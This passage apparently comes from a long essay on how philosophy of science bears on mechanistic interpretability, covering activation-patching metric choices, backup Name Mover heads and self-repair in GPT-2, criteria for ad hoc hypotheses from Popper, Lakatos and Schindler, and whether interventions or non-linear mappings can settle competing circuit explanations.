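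A circuit's score can depend even on whether the margins are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's margin is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, for an average of 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order also gave their circuit substantially higher scores.

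This circuit's scores on individual prompts also varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher on sentences that mention the subject before the indirect object, so a different mix of sentences would have changed the average.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found that such choices affect which heads seem important. They altered a prompt, restored one head's original activation and measured how far the right answer recovered. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, was detected when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, but not when they measured the probability of the right name. The altered prompt had already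 reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, and a head that suppresses the right name can't lower it by more than that. So in this case, someone who defends the claim that head 11.10 suppresses the right name has a good argument for blaming the probability metric.

The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda altered. When they altered the second mention of the subject, they detected at most one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they altered the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method detected all three. They suggest that different alterations trace different information through the model, in which case neither set of results is wrong.

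Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of altering a prompt, swapping in another name and adding random noise to the representation of the name. On a test of factual knowledge in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. Noise also seems to disrupt the mechanism under study. The Name Mover Heads' average attention to the right name was 0.58 on normal sentences but only 0.26 with noise, close to the 0.21 on the wrong name. They therefore recommend swapping words where possible.

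Choices like these also influence which circuit a researcher proposes in the first place. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a family of fast search methods with different settings. In one task, a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters had to complete a date range with a later year. One setting gave a circuit of 28 connections that disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts, and another gave a circuit of 10 connections that disagreed on 20%. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. A third setting differed from the first only in calculating means separately for each position, and its circuit disagreed with the model on 41% of prompts.

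Some of this instability comes from the data. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of cutting a single connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. When Méloux and colleagues drew new random samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the search, pairs of circuits overlapped by only 56% on average across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 samples. They also caution that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good, because larger samples and better approximations might reduce it.

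### The mapping

Interchange interventions also require the assumption that the researcher has looked for a variable in the right place. Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-2 stores the position of the repeated name, but copying one head's output from another sentence does not change the answer as predicted. A defender of the claim can reply that the information is spread over several heads, or lies along one direction within their combined activations, and test again with a new mapping from the variable to the activations.

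A defender of a circuit account can try many mappings. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing interpretations by resampling activations, allows a researcher to rewrite the network in any form that gives the same outputs, for example by splitting one activation into a part that carries the information and a remainder, or by merging several components into one. The method's appendix calls such rewriting "extremely expressive". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which guarantees in principle that a mapping exists for any suitable algorithm, although finding it may not be feasible. If any mapping is allowed, the defender can in principle rescue almost any account by changing the mapping.

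### How the backup heads entered the account

The assumption that the rest of the network behaves as before clearly failed in the indirect object study. Wang and colleagues had good evidence that three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) write the answer. Path patching any of them considerably lowered the model's margin. When a calculation simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a Name Mover's five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

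The circuit seemed to contain several copies of each type of head, so they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check for any they had missed. They had not stated how large a drop they expected, but most of the margin should have disappeared if these heads were the main source of the answer and nothing replaced them. They reported that, "to our surprise", it fell by 5%.

Wang and colleagues gave up the assumption that the other heads would go on as before, rather than conclude that the Name Movers matter little. They left the Name Movers ablated, repeated the path patching and found that heads with small positive effects had become the main contributors. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. Each had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group, a criterion they call arbitrary.

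Of the eight heads, four resemble the Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the subject, and one attends to the subject's second mention and writes against it. The two Negative Name Movers also compensated. Both suppressed the right name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

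The assumption they gave up was a reasonable one to reject. Their version of path patching holds the other attention heads at their original values while it measures one head's direct effect, so those heads cannot compensate as they can under ablation. The earlier evidence for the Name Movers therefore did not depend on the rejected assumption. The repeated measurement also showed that the backup heads' contributions changed after the ablation. This is evidence against the simplest form of redundancy, in which several groups of heads, including the Name Movers, always contribute equally.

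However, the rescue added eight heads to the account and a conditional claim about what they do when others are missing. The revised account no longer predicts that removing the Name Movers will do much damage, and it incorporates the result that contradicted the first version. Later work has tested self-repair more directly. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) obtained stable rankings of the backup heads under four replacement values, whereas *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes some apparent self-repair to counterweights.

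Biologists have met the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage. They conclude that the effect of an intervention always reflects both the target and how the rest of the system responds. Duhem's physiologist, who cuts a nerve root, therefore also needs an assumption about how the rest of the system responds.

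Whether other components compensate can also depend on the replacement value. *Causal scrubbing* describes an imaginary network that normally uses modules 1 and 2 but has learned to use module 3 whenever module 2 is switched off. Setting module 2's output to zero, which is also its mean here, activates the backup, so module 2 seems irrelevant. Resampling the output from another input does not activate the backup, and performance drops. If GPT-2's backup heads work in a similar way, resampling the Name Movers might have lowered the margin by more than 5%.

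### Sharing out the blame

A researcher usually trusts some claims in the failed group more than others. The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that researchers can use these differences, with probability theory, to work out how much the failure should lower their confidence in each claim. Michael Strevens developed a general treatment in 2001.

Suppose that H is the claim that certain heads write the answer, and A the claim that no other heads will compensate for their loss. Before the experiment, a researcher gives H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the ablation must cause a large drop. If either is false, there is a 0.5 chance that it won't. The drop then fails to appear:

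| H | A | Probability before | Chance of no large drop | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The last column gives each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.23. H is true only in the first two rows, so its probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.78. A, which was less certain to begin with, is true only in the first and third rows, so its probability falls further, from 0.6 to about 0.13.

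The obvious objection is that the starting probabilities determine the verdict. If the researcher had begun with 0.6 for H and 0.9 for A, H would have fallen to 0.13 and A to 0.78. The more confident people already are in a circuit, the more readily they will blame the experiment instead of the circuit.

The objection is correct about a single experiment, but the starting probabilities need not be arbitrary, because researchers can test an auxiliary assumption separately. For example, someone might suspect that cutting so many connections would damage any network, whichever ones were cut. *Circuit Condensation* checked this by cutting the same number of random connections. On the indirect object task, median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the circuit and 0.98 after cutting random connections. Such a result gives both critics and defenders a reason to trust the assumption that the damage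 is specific to the circuit.

Further failures also reduce the influence of the starting probability, provided that the experiments rely on different assumptions. In the example, a failed result has a probability of 0.2 if H is true (0.4 × 0.5) and 0.5 if H is false, so it multiplies the odds on H by 0.4. If a second and a third experiment also fail, each with its own auxiliary assumption that has a 0.6 probability of being true, the probability of H falls from 0.78 to 0.59 and then to 0.37. A second failure of the first experiment, with the same assumption, would not lower the probability of H, because all three remaining possibilities make that failure equally likely.

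This is a reason to vary the method deliberately, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does by testing fixed sets of heads under several replacement rules. But changing the method does not always introduce an independent assumption. Self-repair could spoil zero, mean and resample ablations alike, so three such failures might provide little more evidence than one.

The table also assumes that a missing drop is equally likely whichever claim is false, and changing this assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose its probability is instead 0.9 if H is false, but only 0.2 if H is true and other heads compensate, perhaps because compensation is usually partial. With the same starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, H then falls to 0.44 and is more likely false than true. A defender who blames self-repair therefore has to say how much of it to expect. Wang and colleagues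 had no such estimate before they removed the Name Movers, so any probability someone now gives to a 5% drop is a guess made after seeing the result.

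## When is a rescuing assumption ad hoc?

An assumption is ad hoc if someone introduces it only to save an account from contrary evidence and it has no independent support. Wang and colleagues added backup heads to their account only after an experiment went against it. That alone doesn't discredit the addition, because people often discover something true by asking why a prediction failed. Philosophers disagree about what counts as independent support, and the backup heads meet some criteria better than others.

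### New tests and new predictions

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, so Duhem's argument was a problem for him. As Maher explains in *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, nobody can establish the auxiliary assumptions without induction, which Popper rejected. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper therefore proposed a methodological rule that allows a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it increases the "testability of the system in question". Under this rule, a researcher who claims that another part of the network interfered with her ablation has to say which part, or describe another experiment in which the interference should show up.

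Popper also believed that ad hoc hypotheses reduce testability, which is less convincing. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* repeats a counterexample in which bread from one region of France turns out not to nourish anyone, and someone amends "all bread nourishes" to make an exception for that region. The amended claim still makes a prediction about every loaf, so it seems no less testable. Popper's rule nevertheless correctly counts the amendment as ad hoc, because the rule requires a rescuing assumption to increase testability.

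Popper's own example of an ad hoc hypothesis turned out to be testable. In the 1890s, physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, but Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald suggested that objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper said that nobody could test this hypothesis independently, but Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it made a further prediction, which the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment had contradicted. Popper conceded the point, though he still considered the hypothesis less testable than Einstein's special relativity. Einstein had called such hypotheses ad hoc, so a change can apparently add a test and still deserve the label.

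In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Imre Lakatos (1970) made successful prediction, not just testability, the mark of good science. He judged a series of theories together, as a research programme. On his view, a change to a theory must predict something new, and observation must confirm at least some of what it predicts. He distinguished three ways a change can be ad hoc: it makes no new predictions, it makes new predictions that nobody has confirmed, or it does not belong to the programme's own plan for developing its theory. The contraction hypothesis is ad hoc in the second way.

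### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of Le Verrier's position. In 1859, Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds per century more than he could explain, so he proposed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported a small planet, soon named Vulcan, crossing the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never found it. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity accounted for the shift without an extra planet.

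The Neptune and Vulcan proposals both met Popper's standard, since each predicted where astronomers should find a new planet. By Lakatos's standard, Neptune succeeded and Vulcan failed, but nobody could have known this in advance. His standard also implies that the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc for the few months before anyone saw the planet, but Schindler finds no evidence that astronomers ever regarded it that way.

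A determined defender of Vulcan could have claimed that it was too small to see, or that it was really a ring of dust. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2, which would produce the observed shift. This change also affected predictions for other bodies, so it could be tested, and calculations of the Moon's motion later counted against it. But nothing in Newton's theory gave a reason to expect that number.

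### Reasons from theory

Schindler thinks this kind of arbitrariness makes a hypothesis ad hoc. On his definition, a hypothesis that saves a theory from contrary data is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it, even if it is consistent with them.

His main example concerns Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than 28 and 47 degrees from the Sun, respectively. In the Ptolemaic system, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. To keep these two planets near the Sun, astronomers had to stipulate that the centres of their small circles always lie on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in their theory required this. In Copernicus's system, both orbits lie inside the Earth's, so the planets can't appear far from the Sun.

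Schindler also denies that a hypothesis stops being ad hoc when its predictions are confirmed. Suppose a creationist explains fossils as God's playful writing in the rocks. Every new fossil would fit this explanation without making it less ad hoc. That example is weak, as Schindler partly admits, because another fossil is just more evidence of the same kind. The Higgs mechanism in particle physics is a better example. Physicists had complained about its arbitrary features, such as the many particle masses they have to enter by hand, and finding the Higgs boson didn't explain any of them. But this shows only that a hypothesis can be both arbitrary and well confirmed. Schindler would keep such a hypothesis until someone finds a better one, as physicists did with Max Planck's quantisation of energy.

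Schindler's criterion has difficulties too, partly because background theories can be wrong. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody in Copernicus's time could see this. Copernicus replied that the stars were much further away than people thought. Schindler counts this reply as ad hoc because it conflicted with the accepted theories, but it was true.

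It is also unclear whether the data that an assumption is meant to explain can count as a reason to believe it. Schindler says that Newtonian mechanics gave good reasons to believe in Neptune, given the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But Neptune was proposed to explain those irregularities, and any hypothesis that explains a result could be said to have support of this kind. I think Neptune meets the criterion because astronomers already knew that planets disturb one another's orbits and that the solar system could contain unnoticed planets, since William Herschel had found Uranus itself only in 1781. Vulcan had the same support, plus the recent success with Neptune, so it was not ad hoc either when Le Verrier proposed it, although it turned out not to exist. Schindler's criterion therefore helps a researcher decide whether an assumption is reasonable to propose, and Lakatos's whether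 to keep it.

### A formula for ad hocness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose formal versions of several such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Their measure of ad hocness is based on Schindler's account, which he also defends in *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). Let E be the explanation, B the background theories, x the awkward data and H the hypothesis that someone adds to E. Then H is ad hoc if

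P(x | E, H) > P(x | E)  and  P(H | E, B) < P(H)

and its degree of ad hocness is

P(H) − P(H | E, B)

The first condition is that H makes the awkward data more probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the second as requiring that neither E nor B gives evidence for H, but the inequality is stricter. It holds only if E and B together make H less probable. If they have no bearing on H, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

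Suppose that a circuit account predicts a large drop in performance after an ablation, and that no drop occurs. Here are four assumptions that would each explain the result, with invented probabilities:

| What E and B imply about the added assumption | P(H) | P(H given E and B) | Ad hocness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They support it | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| They have no bearing on it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
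| They count against it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| It was far-fetched, and they almost rule it out | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 0.001 |

The only support for the assumption in the second row is the result it explains. Schindler would call it ad hoc, but it does not count as ad hoc under the formula. Another problem is that the score can never be higher than P(H), so a very improbable assumption, such as the one in the last row, always gets a low score. Dividing P(H) by P(H | E, B) instead of subtracting would correct the last row, but the second row would still come out as neutral. Another option is to use −log₂ P(H | E, B), which gives 1, 1.7, 3.3 and 20 bits for the four rows. This penalises every added assumption for its improbability, much as a description length penalises an explanation for its exceptions.

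It is also hard to estimate P(H), the probability of H before anyone takes E or B into account. Someone who ignored everything known about networks would struggle to say how likely compensation between attention heads is. By the rules of probability, P(H | E, B) is lower than P(H) exactly when H is less likely if E and B are both true than if at least one of them is false. With the background held fixed, a more practical question is whether this circuit account makes compensation less likely than rival accounts do.

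A researcher could estimate how likely other heads are to compensate by counting how often they did so in earlier experiments on networks whose mechanisms resemble the one she proposes. She would have to leave out the result that prompted the assumption, because it would favour any assumption that explains it. Her estimate would also depend on which networks she chose to count and on when she made it, since there were very few measurements of self-repair in language models in 2022. Writing down an estimate before each ablation would at least prevent her from adjusting it afterwards.

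### Hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take another criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that good explanations are hard to vary. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no such interchangeable details. It also correctly predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

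Their formula is

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of hv, so that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. Suppose a circuit account has a log accuracy of −40 bits and a complexity of 100 bits, for a total of −140. A clause about backup heads raises the log accuracy to −25. If the clause costs 12 bits, the total rises to −137 and the revised account is better. If it costs 20 bits, the total falls to −145 and the original account was better. For comparison, picking out eight heads from the 141 in GPT-2 small that are not Name Movers takes about 42 bits.

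This formula also differs from its description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that modifying a hard-to-vary explanation should make it less successful on new data, after allowing for complexity. But Acc(E) measures accuracy only on the data the explanation was built to fit, so adding a simple clause to accommodate one contrary result raises the score even if the clause predicts nothing else. The maximum also has to be strict, because replacing Demeter with another god changes neither accuracy nor complexity. The myth therefore lies on a plateau, which can count as a local maximum if ties are allowed.

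The cut-off for including a head in the list of backup heads was arbitrary, so adding or dropping a head near it would probably also make little difference to how well the account fits.

### Later evidence on self-repair

Wang and colleagues made a claim about one model and one task. If the claim holds more generally, other models should also compensate for lost components, and later studies found that they do. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla, a language model with seven billion parameters, and found that later layers compensated. They named this the hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, which counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes the compensation, at least as a general explanation.

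Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from special test sentences to ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablating the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. They found such repair after ablating many later-layer heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The repair was generally incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, and it varied greatly between tokens. Rushing and Nanda doubted that it follows any simple rule.

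Some of this repair, possibly 30%, doesn't require any other head to respond. A language model rescales its running sum before it calculates the logits. Ablating a head tends to make the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this effect from the others. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from changes in the contributions of other heads and MLPs, excluding heads that normally suppress the answer. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the ablated block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

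These studies make it reasonable to suspect self-repair after any ablation, but the claim that something will compensate by some amount is not very testable because it rules out very little. To satisfy Popper, a defender has to say which components will compensate.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a method, CoAx, for finding backup heads. It measures how much the network's output changes when a head is ablated, first with the Name Movers in place and then with them already ablated. The head's score is the second change minus the first. A backup head should matter much more once the Name Movers are gone, while an irrelevant head should matter little in either case. The method doesn't use the right answer or the existing list of backup heads.

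A randomly chosen head from Wang and colleagues' list scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact network reached 67%. The study then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for close matches to the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When it ablated the 16 best matches instead of the Name Movers, the 94% fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the listed heads seem to respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

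The 94% is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang and colleagues also identified the backup heads by measuring effects after removing the Name Movers, so the two methods are variants of the same experiment. A score closer to the original procedure reached 97%. A freezing test provides more independent evidence. After ablating the Name Movers, the study held chosen heads at their values from the intact network, so they could not respond. Freezing the eight heads on the original list reduced the margin between the two names by 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight with the highest CoAx scores reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

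Evidence from other cases is weaker. The study compared CoAx scores with the results of freezing heads in 12 held-out cases across four types of head. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The prompts in these cases were new, but CoAx still had to ablate the first set of heads before it could score the others, so it did not predict from the intact network which heads would take over. The study also used CoAx to complete circuits in eight other models. The heads it chose did better than random heads in all eight, but better than the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

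### Backup heads as a patch

Chen and colleagues argue that several circuits support a task during normal operation. They reject backup accounts, which treat redundancy as an exception that appears only after ablation, and call them "an unsatisfactory patch".

Chen and colleagues are right that the word "backup" exaggerates the difference. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the listed backup heads together contribute 0.57 logits to the right answer before any ablation. But their contribution rises to 1.68 after the Name Movers are ablated, and circuits that simply run side by side would not explain that increase. Chen and colleagues' own removal test also gave little sign that their circuits work independently.

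*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers an alternative in which the backup heads have no special emergency role. It changed the signal from Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from favouring the right name to favouring the wrong one, rather than ablating the heads outright, and measured the response of ten heads in later layers. In seven of them, including five that it lists as backup heads, support for the right name rose roughly in proportion as the signal fell. The response of a head that switches on only in an emergency should instead stay flat and then jump. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, had by far the strongest response, while two of the listed backup heads barely responded.

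This reading also yielded a prediction from the network's weights, which CoAx did not. Heads whose query weights more closely matched the Name Movers' output tended to respond more strongly, with a correlation of 0.82. If that result holds up, the circuit's structure provides a reason to expect compensation, which is what Schindler asks for. However, the sample is only ten heads in one model, and other smooth curves might fit the responses as well as a straight line does. When the study left out the measurement from the intact network, two of the seven heads no longer passed its test, and one head that the Name Movers cannot influence passed it.

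The rescue combines several claims, and they don't all fare equally well:

| Claim | Does it add tests? (Popper) | Have they succeeded? (Lakatos) | Is there a theoretical reason for it? (Schindler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other components make up for lost heads | Few, unless it says which ones or how much | Yes, in several families of models | Weak in 2022, better now |
| The eight listed heads do this in GPT-2 small | Yes | Mostly | Some, but not for the exact list |
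| They are inactive until the Name Movers fail | Yes | No | None so far |
| Dropout produced them | Yes | Not as a general explanation | Some in 2022 |

The general claim about compensation and most of the list of heads therefore belong in the account. But nobody has derived the size of the effect from the circuit. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the margin by 5% in the original study and by 11% in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A researcher who blames self-repair for a failed test of another circuit can't rely on the evidence from this one. She would have to identify the heads that compensate in her own model, freeze them, and show that the missing drop then appears.

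## Can experiments inside the network break the tie?

Two circuit explanations that predict the same outputs may still predict different results when a researcher changes something inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how such a change can break the tie, using a network small enough to check by hand.

### Two pathways to one answer

The network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

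There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0. {A} always outputs X, because A still copies the input and the 0 from B makes no difference. {B} works the same way, and {A, B} leaves the network unchanged, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit makes mistakes, because it always outputs 0.

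Suppose the researcher now sets A or B by hand. When she sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1 for either input. {B} leaves A out, so it implies that the output will still be X, which is wrong when X is 0. When she sets A to 0, the real network still outputs X because B copies the input, but {A} outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. The table gives the proportion of wrong answers if X is 1 half the time:

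| Query | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B set to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives A the value it would have on the other input, so this is an interchange intervention.

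The original tie depended on the replacement value. If the researcher ablates B by giving it its value on a randomly chosen input, {A} is wrong a quarter of the time even when she changes nothing else. An auxiliary assumption, the choice of replacement value, therefore helped create the tie.

The winning circuit also contains every node in the network. Once the queries include interventions on a component, a circuit that omits it can be exactly right only if those interventions never affect the output. Most components of a language model probably have at least a small effect on some output. A circuit that matched the model exactly under every intervention might therefore have to include nearly the whole model, and it would explain very little.

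### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises the example. A researcher has to choose a set of queries about the network and how much weight to give each one, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in an answer. The loss of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over queries q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e implies)

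The question is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest loss, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Familiar scores are special cases. For interchange intervention accuracy, the queries are swaps of internal values, the explanations are mappings between an algorithm and the network, and each answer is either right or wrong, so the accuracy is 1 − L.

Adding queries can shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly but cannot enlarge it, because any explanation that answers all the queries correctly must also answer the original ones correctly.

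This guarantee doesn't extend to explanations that fit only approximately, which is the usual case in language models. Suppose the researcher in the two-pathway example allows only one-node circuits. If her queries are "no intervention" and "A set to 1", {A} has a loss of 0 and {B} a loss of 0.25. Adding "B set to 1" with equal weight gives both a loss of about 0.17. The extra query has created a tie for best, and no one-node circuit fits exactly any more.

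She also knew in advance that A and B were the nodes to change. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### With a free choice of mapping, almost any algorithm fits

In the two-pathway network, A is an obvious place to intervene. Testing a claim about GPT-2's record of which name occurred twice requires a mapping from that variable to the network's activations, and researchers often search for one by gradient descent. A common method, distributed alignment search, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. It replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the conversion until the swaps have the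 effect that the proposed algorithm predicts.

Most studies restrict the conversion to a linear one, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then has a mapping onto any network that performs the task, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, if five assumptions hold:

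- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer;
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

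The proof constructs the mapping one layer at a time. At each layer, the coordinate for a variable must give that variable's value, and the spare coordinates must preserve the values of earlier variables. After any swap, the rest of the network must also produce the output that the algorithm would produce. The activations still contain everything about the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can use all of it. Some activations lead to whichever output is required, so the mapping can convert a swap into those activations.

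In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, a mapping only has to translate a swap that marks "Mary" as the repeated name into activations that make the network output "John". The network need not use those activations to represent names. Sutter and colleagues describe such a mapping as a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem establishes only that a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a small network received four short vectors and learned to judge almost perfectly whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. With linear mappings, an algorithm that compares the two pairs separately fitted the first layers much better than the third, as earlier work had found. With non-linear mappings, it fitted every layer nearly perfectly, so the fit no longer seemed to show where the comparison takes place. The non-linear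 mappings also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. However, an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to mappings that were still too simple.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear mappings made the algorithm fit models of all sizes, and the fit was perfect while the weights were still random. The largest model began to pick the right name at around training step 3,000. The most complex mapping scored nearly 100% from the start, while linear mappings improved roughly in step with the model.

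An untrained model can't compute which name is right, so in these cases the mapping must have supplied the computation. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. An untrained network can similarly reveal false findings in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried this with linear classifiers that read a text's sentiment from the language model BERT. The classifiers beat guessing in every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their scores in any layer from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' most complex mapping would fail the same comparison, since it scores as well on untrained models as on trained ones.

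Researchers can also test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low, which suggests that the mapping had memorised facts about particular names. The theorem implies that some mapping would handle all the names, including new ones, so this check works in practice only because a researcher with limited data probably won't find that mapping.

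She could instead allow only linear mappings. This restriction would be an auxiliary assumption about how networks store information, and the evidence for it is mixed. Days of the week, for instance, seem to lie on a circle in some language models. Sutter and colleagues find linear mappings intuitively more trustworthy here, because the mappings' scores followed the model's own progress, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

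### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear mappings can also produce effects that are hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x from input to output. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The first neuron is disconnected, so its value never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it. Only the third carries x to the output.

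Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where it was 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. She replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a direction midway between the first two neurons. Their sum then changes from 1 to 5, while the difference between them stays at 1. The new activations are (3, 2, 1), so the change in the disconnected first neuron has activated the dormant second one, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the effect expected of a direction that carries the input, but the network doesn't use that direction in normal operation.

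Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the indirect object task, but Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this MLP that seemed to record which name came first. They found another in the running sum after layer 8, through which all information at the last word has to pass. They patched along each direction with values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, trying to make the model prefer the wrong name. They then repeated each test after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later components cannot read.

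| Patched with values from the other sentence | Average fall in the margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the unreadable part of the direction in the running sum barely changed its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accepted that direction as a genuine record of the order. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, so they called this direction an illusion.

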